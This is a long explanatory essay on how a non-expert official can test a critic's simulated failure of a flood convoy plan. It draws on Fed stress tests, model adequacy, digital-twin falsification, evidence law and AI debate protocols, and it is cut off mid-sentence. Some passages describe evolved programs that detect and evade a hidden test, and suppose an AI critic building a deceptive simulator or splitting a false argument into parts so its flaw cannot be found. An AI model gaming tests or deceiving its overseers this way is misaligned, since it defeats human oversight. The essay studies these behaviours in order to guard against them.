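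Replacing the measure doesn't always solve the problem. Another researcher wanted to evolve creatures that could jump, and first scored them by how high their centre of gravity rose above the ground. Some scored well by being tall and standing still. The researcher then scored them by how far their lowest block got from the ground. The search produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air. They scored extremely well, and the researcher discovered how only by watching them move.

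*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also uses AlphaEvolve, makes it the mathematician's job to design checkers whose scores "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics". The official should likewise make sure that the definition of failure reflects what the town needs, and that both sides accept it before anyone runs the simulator. The official should also ask to see when each truck arrived, since "failed" could mean that one truck was late or that 40 were.

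### What did the simulation leave out?

A critic can leave something out of the simulator that would have saved the plan. If the simulator omits a ferry that really exists, every truck has to queue at the bridge, and nothing in the run will look wrong. One advantage of debate is that the planner has an incentive to point out the omission. But every simulator leaves something out, so the planner can also dismiss any run by saying that something is missing. An official who accepted that reply would have to ignore every simulation.

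A reasonable rule requires the objector to name the missing factor and estimate how much it would change the result, and in which direction. "Real drivers would find a way" does not meet this standard. "A ferry could take some of the trucks" gives a factor and a direction, but not a size. The bridge takes one truck an hour and the last truck is nine hours late, so the ferry would have to get at least nine trucks to the town by hour 48. The official can telephone the ferry operator to find out whether it could. If the ferry can carry 12 trucks in time, the simulated failure no longer counts against the plan. If it can carry only three, the ferry helps, but the last truck still arrives at hour 54, six hours late.

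The engineers who discounted the prediction of damage to Columbia would not have met this standard, because they said that the dense lower layer of each tile would make the damage less than predicted, but not by how much. But the rule shouldn't require a precise estimate. A planner who can show that the ferry takes at least nine trucks doesn't need to know whether it could take 12 or 15. The official can allow for factors that nobody has thought of by widening the margin of error, which has to extend in both directions because an unknown factor could delay the trucks as well as speed them up.

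Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, has raised this type of objection to a much larger simulation, the Fed's stress tests of big banks. *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) points out that the tests ignore contagion, the further damage that would spread if several large banks got into trouble together. He says contagion would probably make the losses worse, but doesn't estimate by how much. He wants the Fed to compensate by making cautious assumptions elsewhere in the models. This seems sensible when only the direction of the effect is known, though it leaves open how much caution is enough.

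### Should the simulator be secret?

In the stress tests, the Fed simulates a severe recession and estimates how far each large bank's capital, its cushion against losses, would fall. It uses the results to decide how much capital each bank must hold, even if the recession never happens. For years, the Fed and the banks have disagreed about how much of the simulator the banks should be allowed to see.

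Nobody can properly challenge a simulator they can't examine. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, had complained of "the absence of any meaningful appeals process". In June 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) announced that the simulated recession had reduced the banks' main capital ratio by 1.8 percentage points. It said the drop was smaller than in recent years partly because of "unintended volatility in the models", so some of the apparent improvement came from the simulator rather than the banks.

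Groups representing the banks sued the Fed in December 2024. In October 2025 the Fed proposed changes to the tests, which Michelle Bowman (2025) said would include disclosing all the models that determine the banks' hypothetical losses and revenues, and inviting public comment on them.

Barr, who cast the only vote against the proposal, predicted that banks would exploit the published models. They could buy riskier assets where the models underestimate the risk, or adjust their balance sheets for the test. They could also take out temporary hedges that reduce simulated losses but could not realistically be maintained in a crisis. According to FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*, Barr had earlier compared full disclosure to handing out a test in advance. A bank could arrange its business to suit the simulator in these ways without reporting anything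 false.

Keeping a test secret doesn't reliably prevent this. Lehman and colleagues describe how a researcher, Ofria, tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. Ofria ran an undisclosed test on each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The test's inputs never changed, so the organisms evolved to recognise them and stop reproducing during the test. When Ofria varied the inputs, the organisms evolved to perform only some of the time the tasks that sped up their reproduction, so some of them passed. Ofria closed the loophole only by tracking how fast each line of organisms reproduced and removing any that would outpace its ancestors. Banks that take a similar test every year may also learn a good deal from the results, even if they never see the models.

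Barr also warned of a "one-way ratchet", in which banks object to whatever makes the test too harsh and ignore whatever makes it too lenient. The same could happen with a convoy simulator whose errors cancel out. If only the planner reviews it, the planner will correct the errors that delay the trucks and leave those that speed them up. A debate gives some protection, because the critic has an incentive to find the remaining errors.

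The proposal also changed the models. Barr calculated that the new models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised the projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. The Fed expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of this. Barr doubted the offset would last, because the new revenue model used the banks' own estimates of some income and expenses, which gave the banks a reason to be optimistic. The governors also disagreed about the scenario. Barr considered the recession proposed for 2026 mild by past standards. According to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*, Stephen Miran thought the scenario's assumptions appeared implausible.

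PwC's *Fed stress test scenarios and SCB freeze* (2026) reports that after the first round of public comment, the Fed largely kept the scenario's severity, including the fall in commercial property prices, and corrected an error in the published model documentation. But the Fed decided to leave banks' existing capital requirements in place until 2027 so that it could first revise the models in response to comments (Federal Reserve, 2026). Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, described this as the stagnation that public comment was bound to cause, because the requirements would no longer reflect the banks' latest risks.

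The Federal Reserve (2026) finalized the changes on 30 September 2026. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the vote was 6–1, with Barr again opposed. Each year the Fed will invite comment on the scenarios and on material changes to the models. The bank associations had wanted to comment on every change, according to Mondo Visione. From 2028, the Fed will also average each bank's results over two years. According to 鲍 (Bao) in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese news report on the vote, the Fed expects yearly swings in capital requirements to fall by about half, with no material effect on the overall level of the requirements.

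It is too early to know how much the banks will game the published models. Bao also quotes Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, who thinks the Fed should stop using the tests to set capital requirements and instead use them to find weaknesses and challenge the banks' assumptions. Banks would then gain less from gaming the tests, because a good score would no longer reduce the capital they have to hold.

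The convoy official has an easier problem because the planner, unlike a bank that can't freeze its business, can commit to a plan before seeing the critic's simulator. The critic can then disclose the whole model without the planner tailoring the plan to it. If the critic refuses to disclose the model, the official should give its runs little weight unless other evidence confirms the failure. If the planner revises the plan after studying the simulator, the new version may avoid the queue at the simulated bridge without making the real convoy any faster. The official should therefore test it on scenarios the planner hasn't seen, preferably in a different simulator.

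## How can a judge test whether a simulator is good enough?

Even with full access to the critic's simulator, the official must decide how far to believe it. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues for testing whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, not whether it is good in general. It makes little sense to test whether a model is true, because modellers usually know from the start that some of its assumptions are false.

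On Parker's definition, a model is adequate for a purpose in a given type of use if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. For example, Parker describes a model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level when a hurricane is near the coast, which might be used to predict whether the water will exceed a dangerous level at certain places within 48 hours. The type of use includes who runs the model (forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center), how they run it, and the circumstances, such as a climate like today's. Changing any of these can make an adequate model inadequate. A convoy simulator might be adequate for a traffic engineer but inadequate for the official, who wouldn't notice an absurd input.

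A model can be adequate for one purpose and not for another. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but did not discount those models when estimating some other variables.

The official should therefore have the critic write down the claim before any testing begins. The critic might write, "When the valley road closes on the first day of a flood, this simulator never predicts that the last of 40 loaded trucks will arrive more than nine hours later than it actually would." This claim can be true even if the simulator is wrong about fuel costs or about when the first truck arrives.

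A judge can sometimes reject a model from its description alone. Parker's example is a climate model that represents the ocean as a slab with no internal currents, which can't show how currents will change as the planet warms. A road simulator that lets any number of trucks cross a bridge at once likewise can't show how long a queue will last, however well it predicts driving times.

People who build a simulator may not know what others will use it for. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that adequacy for purpose can stop being a good standard when the people who generate data are separated from those who use it. Wallis's example comes from research on microbes, but a critic who borrows the city's rush-hour simulator is similarly separated from its developers. They can't vouch for a use they never considered, so the critic has to supply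 the evidence.

### Repeating the run and checking its conditions

The easiest test is to run the case again. The official should start from the planner's written plan rather than the critic's input file, which may contain 44 trucks instead of 40 or an old departure time. If the last truck again arrives at hour 57, the critic has reported the run accurately. If the program uses random numbers, for example to decide which trucks break down, the official should repeat the run with different numbers. However, rerunning the case checks only the critic's report of the run, not the model.

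The official can then compare the conditions of the run with those in which somebody has checked the simulator. This comparison would have ruled out Crater, the debris formula that engineers used far outside its tested range before the loss of Columbia. The comparison is harder when several conditions change at once. Suppose the developers checked the convoy simulator against single trucks on wet roads and 50-truck convoys on dry ones. A run with 40 trucks on a wet road is within the tested range for both weather and convoy size, but nobody has tested the combination. Drivers may leave longer gaps in the wet, and checks against single trucks would not show whether the simulator accounts for this.

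Scientists often have to test a model in conditions that differ from the ones they want to predict. Parker points out that they don't want to wait for a breach at a nuclear reactor to learn whether they can predict how radioactive material would spread, so they may check their model on other materials in other places. If those places are fairly flat and the land around the reactor is hilly, good results there support the model only weakly. The official has to decide how much such a difference matters, and will probably need help from a driver or an engineer.

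If the plan lies outside the range of conditions in which the simulator was tested, a simulated failure is weaker evidence that the plan would fail, but that gives the official no reason to think it will work.

### Comparing the simulator with past and new trips

The official needs to know how the simulator does on convoys that succeeded, as well as whether it reproduces the past failures a critic will naturally point to. A program that made every convoy late would reproduce all of those failures. Suppose the district has records of four late convoys and six punctual ones, and the simulator shows all four late ones as late, but also five of the six punctual ones. If these rates are typical and 20% of plans fail, a simulated failure raises the probability of a real one only from 20% to 23%.

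Checking the simulator against the six punctual convoys is a better test, but a small one. A simulator that wrongly predicts failure for 39% of sound plans would still get all six right about one time in 20.

Parker describes a similar check by researchers who modelled water policy for the Rhine delta. They simulated past years and compared the results with records of the water level in an important group of lakes, to see whether the model put the level on the correct side of the threshold at which serious damage begins. This is a good way to test a simulator for a yes-or-no decision, because an error matters only if it changes the answer.

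A blind prediction, like those in the Sandia contests, is stronger evidence than a match with old records. The official can ask each side for a written forecast with a margin of error, and make the measurement only after collecting both forecasts. The official should choose a measurement whose result the sides disagree about. If both expect an empty truck to cross the plain in three hours, watching one do so won't help the official choose between them.

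Suppose the critic predicts that a loaded truck will take 60 minutes to cross the hill bridge and the planner predicts 40. With the planner's figure, the last truck would reach the town before hour 44, so whether the convoy is late depends on which figure is right. The official borrows three loaded trucks from a depot near the bridge, and they take 58, 61 and 63 minutes. The critic's simulator has passed a test that it could easily have failed, while the planner's was wrong on the point that matters most. But a test with three trucks can't show what happens when 40 arrive together, or whether crossings are slower at night.

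### Varying the inputs and removing the cause

When nobody can measure an input, the official can work out how wrong the estimate would have to be to change the result, which engineers call sensitivity analysis. The critic's run ends at hour 57 (15 hours to reach the bridge, 40 to cross it and 2 to reach the town). If only the crossing time changes, the convoy arrives on time when each crossing takes 46.5 minutes or less. If only the drive to the bridge changes, making it three hours shorter still gets the last truck there late, at hour 54. The crossing time therefore deserves more attention than the drive.

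Changing one input at a time can miss a combination of changes that would make the plan work. If each crossing takes 50 minutes, the convoy arrives after hour 50, which is too late. But if the trucks also reach the bridge three hours sooner, the last one arrives shortly after hour 47, which is in time. Even testing every combination covers only the factors in the simulator, so it would miss a ferry that the simulator leaves out.

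The official should also ask the critic what causes the simulated failure, and then have the simulation rerun without that cause. Parker notes that modellers sometimes leave out a process they know to be real to learn what it contributes. If the critic blames the queue at the bridge, the official can ask for a run in which all the trucks cross at once. The last truck then arrives at hour 18, which confirms that the queue makes the simulated convoy late. If it had still arrived at hour 50, the critic would have been wrong about the cause, and the official might have spent the day checking the wrong thing. Halliburton ran a test of this kind when it simulated the Macondo well with six centralizers and with 21.

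A failure can persist in this test even when the critic is right. If the trucks would also run out of fuel on the hill, the convoy is late with or without the queue. Removing both problems would reveal this. A judge can also change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which the program lists identical trucks. If the convoy then arrives on time, the failure probably comes from a fault in the software.

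None of this shows that the queue would form in reality. It does tell the official which fact to check at the real bridge.

### When two simulators agree

Running the plan in a second simulator can provide strong evidence, but only if the second one makes different mistakes. In the earlier example, one simulated failure raised the probability of a real one from 20% to 60%, because the simulator fails 90% of bad plans and 15% of sound ones. Suppose a second simulator has the same rates and errs independently, and it also shows the plan failing. Then

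P(*F* | both show failure) = (0.2 × 0.9²) / (0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.15²) = 0.162 / 0.180 = 90%

If the second simulator shares all the first one's flaws, it will always give the same verdict, so its agreement leaves the probability at 60%. Most pairs probably share some flaws but not all. The table assumes that the second simulator copies the first one's verdict in some share of cases and errs independently in the rest.

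| Share of cases in which the second simulator copies the first | Probability of real failure when both show failure |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 20% | 81% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 100% | 60% |

If the second simulator is independent and disagrees with the first, showing the plan succeeding, the probability of failure drops to 15%, which is lower than before anyone ran either simulator. A planner who believes in the plan should therefore want an independent simulator as much as the critic does.

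The official can check whether two simulators are independent by seeing whether they make the same mistakes on old cases. Comparing the programs' names isn't enough, because two companies may use the same map, the same formula for how drivers behave, or software that the same AI system wrote. If each simulator wrongly fails six out of 40 sound plans, independent simulators should both fail the same sound plan about once. If they share five of the six mistakes, they are nearly the same simulator for this purpose. The old cases should resemble the plan, since the driving studies showed that the same pair of simulators can be reliable for one system and poor for another.

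### Refuting a digital twin with hospital records

None of these tests removes the bias that people's choices introduce into past records. If dispatchers send convoys over the hill only when the road there looks sound, the road will seem safer in the records than it would be for a convoy that had to take it in any condition. A simulator could match those records perfectly and still be wrong about what would happen if the official ordered the trucks over the hill.

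Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, work out what such records can and can't establish. They call a twin "interventionally correct" if, for any starting condition and any sequence of actions, its outcomes have the same distribution as the real outcomes would if somebody took those actions. A correct twin gives the right probabilities but may still mispredict what happens to an individual patient or convoy.

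Observational records, which come from watching people act rather than from an experiment, can't establish that a twin is correct in this sense. Each record contains only the outcome of the actions people took, so many different assumptions about the outcomes of other actions fit the records equally well. More records don't help, because every new one has the same gap. Cornish and colleagues point out that this is a standard result in the study of causes, but think it is less well known among people who work on digital twins.

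Researchers can compare the twin with the records directly if nothing outside the records influenced both the choices people made and the outcomes. Statisticians call this assumption the absence of unmeasured confounding. A trial that assigns treatments at random guarantees it. It rarely holds in an ordinary hospital, because doctors respond to things they see at the bedside and don't write down.

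Cornish and colleagues therefore try to refute a twin instead of certifying it. They start from a method that the economist Charles Manski published in 1990, which replaces each missing outcome with the best and worst possible values. Suppose dispatchers sent a convoy over the hill in 80 of 100 floods, and 20 of those convoys were late. In the other 20 floods they used a different route. If they had sent all 100 convoys over the hill, at least 20 would have been late, and at most 40 if the other 20 were all late too. The true rate for these floods is therefore between 20% and 40%, whatever the dispatchers' reasons for choosing each route. A simulator that makes 60% of such convoys late is wrong, but the records can't prove that one that makes 30% late is right.

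The width of the range equals the share of cases in which people did something else. If dispatchers had used the hill road in only ten of the 100 floods, and three of those convoys had been late, the range would run from 3% to 93%, and almost any prediction would fall within it.

This is a serious problem for a series of treatments, since few patients get exactly the same drugs and doses hour after hour. Cornish and colleagues narrow the range by studying subgroups defined by what happened during treatment, such as patients whose blood pressure is still low after two hours, because many patients in such a subgroup may receive the same treatment. But if a patient received a different treatment in the first hour, nobody knows whether the treatment under study would have put that patient in the subgroup. With their new method, the researchers include such patients if their readings fit the subgroup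 until their treatment differed, and then assume the best or worst outcome for them. They prove that nobody can narrow the range further without extra assumptions.

The researchers applied the method to Pulse, an open-source simulator of the human body. They used records from the MIMIC-III database for 11,677 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They looked at the first four hours of each patient's stay and at two kinds of treatment, intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. They chose which predictions to test using 5% of the patients, then tested them on the other 95%, so that they didn't confirm a fault with the same data that led them to suspect it.

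This produced 1,442 hypotheses about 14 quantities, such as heart rate and skin temperature. Each was that Pulse's average for one subgroup and treatment was not below the range, or that it was not above it. The researchers rejected a hypothesis only when the difference was too large for chance to explain, with a correction that kept the risk of any wrong rejection to 5%. They rejected hypotheses about 10 of the 14 quantities. The table shows four of these quantities, and how many hypotheses the researchers rejected using Manski's original method without accounting for what happened along the way.

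| Quantity | Error in Pulse | Rejected by the new method | Rejected by Manski's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chloride in the blood | Too low | 24 of 94 | 1 of 46 |
| Sodium in the blood | Too high | 21 of 94 | 9 of 46 |
| Skin temperature | Too low | 10 of 86 | 9 of 46 |
| Glucose in the blood | Too high | 5 of 96 | 1 of 46 |

Comparing Pulse directly with the patients' records would have been misleading. Cornish and colleagues show this with blood bicarbonate in two subgroups. Pulse looks closer to the patients' average in the subgroup where the method refutes it than in the other, where it may still be correct.

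Pulse may still be useful despite the rejected hypotheses. Someone who wants to predict blood pressure may not care much about chloride, and the researchers rejected only two of 154 hypotheses about systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a blood-pressure reading. However, the hypotheses that survived don't show that Pulse is right about anything. The researchers also replaced any value outside the middle 60% of those recorded with the nearest end of that range, so they could have missed errors about extreme cases. Their conclusions apply to future patients only if those patients resemble the ones in the records.

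Nobody has ever sent 40 trucks over the hill in a flood, so the method's range for the whole convoy plan runs from 0% to 100%. No quantity of old records can refute what either side's simulator predicts for the whole plan, though records of single trucks could refute part of the simulator. A small experiment would give the official better evidence that a simulator is right than a large archive would. For example, the official could toss a coin to decide which of the next 20 ordinary deliveries go over the hill.

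### More evidence for riskier decisions

Every test takes time, so the official needs a way to decide how many are enough. Engineering standards require more evidence when more depends on the simulation. NASA wrote its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, after the loss of Columbia. Engineers using it consider how bad the consequences of a wrong decision would be, and how much the decision relies on the simulation rather than on other evidence. Under the first version, published in 2008, they also scored a simulation from 0 to 4 on eight factors, including verification, validation, the quality of the input data and how much the results change when the inputs do.

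The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) used the same idea for medical devices in its 2018 standard V&V 40. A company first states the question it wants to answer and the context of use, which is the model's specific role in answering it. The company rates the risk by combining the model's influence on the decision with the harm a wrong decision could do. It then sets a goal for each kind of evidence in proportion to that risk, and checks whether the evidence meets the goals. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on this standard in its 2023 guidance for companies that submit simulations of devices. The guidance covers models based on physics or biological mechanisms, and excludes standalone machine-learning models.

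Suppose a company simulates ten designs of a bone screw. If it uses the results only to choose which design to test in a laboratory, a mistake wastes some laboratory time. If the simulation replaces the laboratory test, the same mistake could put a weak screw in a patient, so the company needs much better evidence that the simulation is accurate. Similarly, the critic's run may already be good enough for the convoy official to send a scout to the bridge, but not nearly good enough to justify cancelling the convoy.

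These standards fit the convoy official's problem imperfectly. A regulator can usually refuse a new device until the evidence improves, but the official has no such safe option. Ignoring a weak simulation means sending the trucks, and people may go thirsty if the simulation was right. So the official can't simply require more proof from the critic, and must weigh the harm from a false alarm against the harm from false confidence.

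The standards also give more guidance on what kinds of evidence to collect than on how to obtain or combine it. Cornish and colleagues find "a significant gap" between such guidelines and a procedure that people could apply to a real twin. Parker makes a related complaint about the Rhine study. Its researchers answered a series of questions about their model, found every answer favourable, and concluded that it was adequate, but they didn't explain why those answers together were enough.

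### What courts require

Trial judges have faced the official's problem for decades, since they must decide whether to admit expert evidence that they couldn't have produced themselves. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families claimed that a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. The US Supreme Court held that a federal judge must check whether an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid and applies to the facts of the case. It suggested several factors for judges to consider:

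- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether other scientists have reviewed it and a journal has published it
- its known or potential rate of error, and whether standards govern its use
- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it

The error rate is the most useful of these to the convoy official, if it comes from plans like this one. Publication and general acceptance are weaker signs, since traffic engineers might all accept a road simulator that nobody has tried in a flood. The Court also required the evidence to fit the question, and warned that a method can be valid for one purpose and not for another, which is close to Parker's view of models. Its example was the phases of the moon, which may help show whether a certain night was dark, but not whether someone was likely to behave irrationally that night.

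Passing the *Daubert* test only makes evidence admissible. The judge must find that the method is more likely than not reliable, and a jury then decides how much the evidence proves. A simulator can be reliable enough to admit even if its results leave a 40% chance that the plan would work.

The *Daubert* factors apply to experts, which leaves a gap when a witness presents a computer's output without understanding it. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of someone who ran a facial-recognition program and "has no idea how the system works". Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee that drafts changes to the US rules of evidence. In 2025 the committee proposed Rule 707 to close the gap. The rule would apply when a party offers "machine-generated" evidence without an expert and the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony.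 The output would then have to meet the standards for experts, which require sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Department of Justice opposed.

Furman reports that some commenters thought the committee should wait because no problem had yet appeared, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said the problem was already occurring in criminal cases. Most thought that "machine-generated" was too broad. Commenters also disagreed about whether a court should ever admit such output without an expert to explain it. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule to cover only "artificial intelligence", to require advance notice to the other side, and to require an expert except in exceptional circumstances.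 It decided to consult technical experts before asking for comment on the new version.

It is unclear whether the new version would cover an ordinary simulator. The draft defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can, for objectives that people set, make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". A literal reading might include a program that predicts when trucks will arrive, although few engineers would call it AI.

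The committee's draft note is more useful to the official than the rule itself because it lists what a judge should consider, including whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case, whether others can reproduce or audit the output, whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether the opponent has had enough information about how it works. Under the note, if nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, the judge should usually exclude them, but validation studies that show a low error rate can overcome this. That exception seems right, because a good record on similar cases is better evidence than a fluent explanation.

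No version of Rule 707 is in force in late 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the committee scheduled an October symposium on whether it needs the rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" their project on AI rules. Law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes, in an abstract included in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), that the proposal did not survive public comment. That is true of the original wording, but the committee still has its redraft. Bellin thinks existing rules can handle experts who rely on AI but leave a gap for other witnesses. For example, no rule squarely prevents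 a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

### What the official can do alone

An official with no technical training can do several of these checks. Rerunning the case takes a computer and the planner's document. Checking past convoys only requires counting, as long as the official insists on seeing the ones that arrived on time too. Without reading any code, the official can collect two written forecasts before a measurement and ask for a run with the bridge queue removed. To compare the plan with the tested range, the official needs only a list of the conditions in which the developers checked the simulator.

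The official needs help to interpret some of the results. A driver can judge whether wet roads change the gaps between trucks, and the bridge engineer can judge whether 46 minutes is a plausible crossing time. The official also needs a specialist to choose realistic ranges for many inputs, assess whether two simulators are independent, and calculate bounds from old records. The specialist shouldn't work for either side, and the official should ask narrow questions, since "Is this a good simulator?" tends to get a vague answer.

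The tests also differ in how easily a dishonest critic could cheat on them. A capable AI system that wrote the simulator could make it reproduce every past convoy, respond sensibly when someone changes an input, and give the same answer on every rerun. The AI could also write a second simulator that agreed with the first. But it can't change how long a loaded truck takes to cross the real bridge. An official who suspects the critic, or has time for only one test, should choose a measurement that both sides have already committed to a forecast of.

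## How should a debate about a simulated failure be run?

A debate can help the official choose among many possible tests, but only if the two sides argue about one thing at a time. The planner and the critic may disagree about whether the simulator shows the last truck arriving at hour 57, or about whether real trucks would be that late. A computer can settle the first question but not the second. The official should still start with the simulator, because this often reveals which fact about the road the rest of the argument depends on.

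### Finding the step where two runs diverge

Suppose both systems say they ran the same program on the same inputs, but the critic reports that the last truck arrives at hour 57 and the planner reports hour 47. If the program takes a few minutes, the official should run it. But some simulations take weeks on large computers, and the official then needs a way to find out which system is right without repeating the whole calculation.

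*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called refereed delegation, which it traces to work by Canetti and colleagues in 2013. If two parties' runs begin in the same state but end in different ones, there must be a step that both runs started in the same state and finished in different states. At least one party must have computed that step wrongly. A referee can find the step by repeatedly halving the stretch of the run that contains it, then carry out only that step to check the parties' results.

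The convoy simulator advances one minute at a time, so a 57-hour run has 3,420 steps. The official first asks both sides for the state at minute 1,710. The critic has 13 trucks across the hill bridge and the planner has 18, so the runs diverged earlier. At minute 855, both have all 40 trucks still short of the bridge, so the runs diverged after that. Within 12 questions, the official reaches the minute when the first truck drives onto the bridge. The truck takes 60 minutes to cross in the critic's run and 45 in the planner's. Under the program's rule, trucks of up to 20 tonnes take 45 minutes and heavier ones take 60. The official reads the line of the input file that lists each truck at 22 tonnes, which confirms that the critic applied the rule correctly.

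*Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) calculates that the official's work in this search grows with the logarithm of the run's length, so a run twice as long needs only one more question. Before the questions begin, the official has both sides send a hash of each state so that neither can change its account later. A hash is a short code computed from the data, and in practice nobody can alter the data without changing the code.

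Refereed delegation finds the correct result if at least one party is honest. If both report different false results, the referee will expose one and accept the other. The planner and the critic want opposite verdicts, so they are unlikely to tell the same lie, but they may both use the same faulty copy of the program. They would then agree on a wrong result, and the search would never start.

Honest parties can also disagree because computers round their results. (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) can differ in the sixteenth decimal place, and different chips may add numbers in different orders. The search could then lead the official to a harmless rounding difference. Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order of the arithmetic on every machine. It slowed a small language model by about 60% on one type of chip. That is a small increase compared with a cryptographic proof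 of the result, which takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original calculation. For the convoy, the two sides also need to agree on one version of the program and one set of random numbers.

### Steps that only a person can judge

A computer can't check every step of a wargame, because an umpire decides some of them. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) extends the search for a disputed step to calculations that include human judgments. In the paper's simplest protocol, one debater describes the state halfway through, and the other chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this until one step remains, and the judge checks it. In another version, one debater writes out the whole calculation and the opponent points to one supposed mistake.

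In both versions, the number of human judgments stays the same however long the calculation is. The debate is called "doubly efficient" because an honest debater also does little more work than it would take to solve the problem. The original debate proposal by Irving and colleagues could require an honest debater to simulate an exponential number of steps, which no real system could do.

The version with the full written calculation relies on cross-examination. The judge or a debater questions separate copies of an AI system, and the copies can't see one another's answers. If a critic has invented part of a run, its copies may contradict one another. For example, the official could ask one copy when truck 12 left the bridge and another when truck 13 drove onto it.

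People often disagree about a judgment, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let a debater state a probability, such as a 75% chance that a person would accept an umpire's ruling. If the opponent objects, the judge puts the question to a sample of people and compares their answers with the stated probability. But small errors can add up. Suppose a plan needs 100 independent things to go right, and the planner gives each a 99.9% chance when the true figure is 99%. The planner's figures imply a 90% chance of success, but the real chance is 37%. Each figure is off by less than one percentage point, so exposing any one error might take hundreds of samples. The guarantee therefore assumes a limit on how much small changes in the judgments can change the final answer, and the number of judgments needed grows with the square of that limit.

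### When the disputed step is a fact about the world

The official now knows that the program produces an arrival at hour 57. That is weak evidence of when the real convoy would arrive, but the search has also identified the claim that matters, that a 22-tonne truck takes an hour to cross the hill bridge. The planner can admit that the critic ran the program correctly and still dispute that claim. The official then needs outside evidence, such as how long a few loaded trucks take to cross the bridge.

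Timing the trucks is worthwhile because the last one would arrive before the deadline if the planner's figure of 45 minutes were right. If the convoy would be late with either figure, the official could skip the timing at the bridge and ask the planner for another objection.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from software. One AI system writes a large program and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value, and the writer defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer then disputes a single call to a shared library, the writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company's computers run a different version of the library. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the program.

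Theories of debate let the judge check claims by consulting an "oracle", which stands for human judgment and for other sources such as sensor readings. But doubly-efficient debate assumes that the debaters can predict the oracle's answers accurately, and perhaps neither AI system knows how long a truck takes to cross a flooded bridge. *Refereed Learning* (2025) studies how two competing systems could help a weak judge learn the properties of something it can query but not look inside, and finds that the known methods of refereed delegation do not appear to apply directly. A flooded district is a much harder case, since most queries require sending someone there.

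The search also finds only steps on which the two sides disagree, so it will miss a wrong driving speed that both accept. It will also miss a ferry that the simulator leaves out, because no step mentions the ferry. The planner has to raise such an omission separately.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

So far, the planner has known which step to dispute. A dishonest debater can prevent this by splitting a false claim into many parts so that nobody can tell which parts are false. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with prime numbers. For example, a dishonest debater might claim that a 600-digit product of two large primes is itself prime. The debater divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. A quick test shows the number isn't prime, so both debaters know at least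 one of these claims is false. But nobody knows a fast way to find the factors, so the honest debater can't say which range to check.

Something similar could happen with a road simulator. Suppose the critic's run had ended at hour 50, and the simulator used separate speeds for 64 stretches of the hill road. The planner has good statistical grounds for believing that the simulated drive is four hours too long, but they are too technical for the official to follow. If the planner is right, the convoy would arrive on time, but the planner doesn't know which speeds are wrong. If the rules make it pick one stretch to dispute, it will probably pick one with a correct speed and lose.

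In prover-estimator debate, first released in 2025, the planner doesn't have to pick out the faulty section. The critic, as prover, splits the road into eight sections and claims that the simulated time for each is right. The planner, as estimator, only has to give probabilities. If just one section is wrong and neither side knows which, the planner can give each section a one-in-eight chance of being wrong. The critic must then choose a section where it thinks that figure is mistaken and say whether it is too high or too low. It will probably choose a sound section, where the figure is off by only one eighth. If the critic splits that section into eight stretches and the planner divides the one-eighth chance evenly among them, the error shrinks to 1/64. The critic's reward is proportional to the error it exposes, so it gets almost nothing for an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

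An honest critic can still win, because the rewards grow each round and human judgment decides the last one. A prover that has told the truth throughout can therefore recover whatever it lost to a stubborn estimator. But the estimator has to consider every combination of true and false parts, so its work grows exponentially with the number of parts in each split, from 256 combinations for eight parts to about 18 billion billion for 64.

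The honest prover's guarantee also requires the argument to be stable. Suppose each part of an argument has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong. The argument is stable with parameter *ρ* if, however the errors are related to one another,

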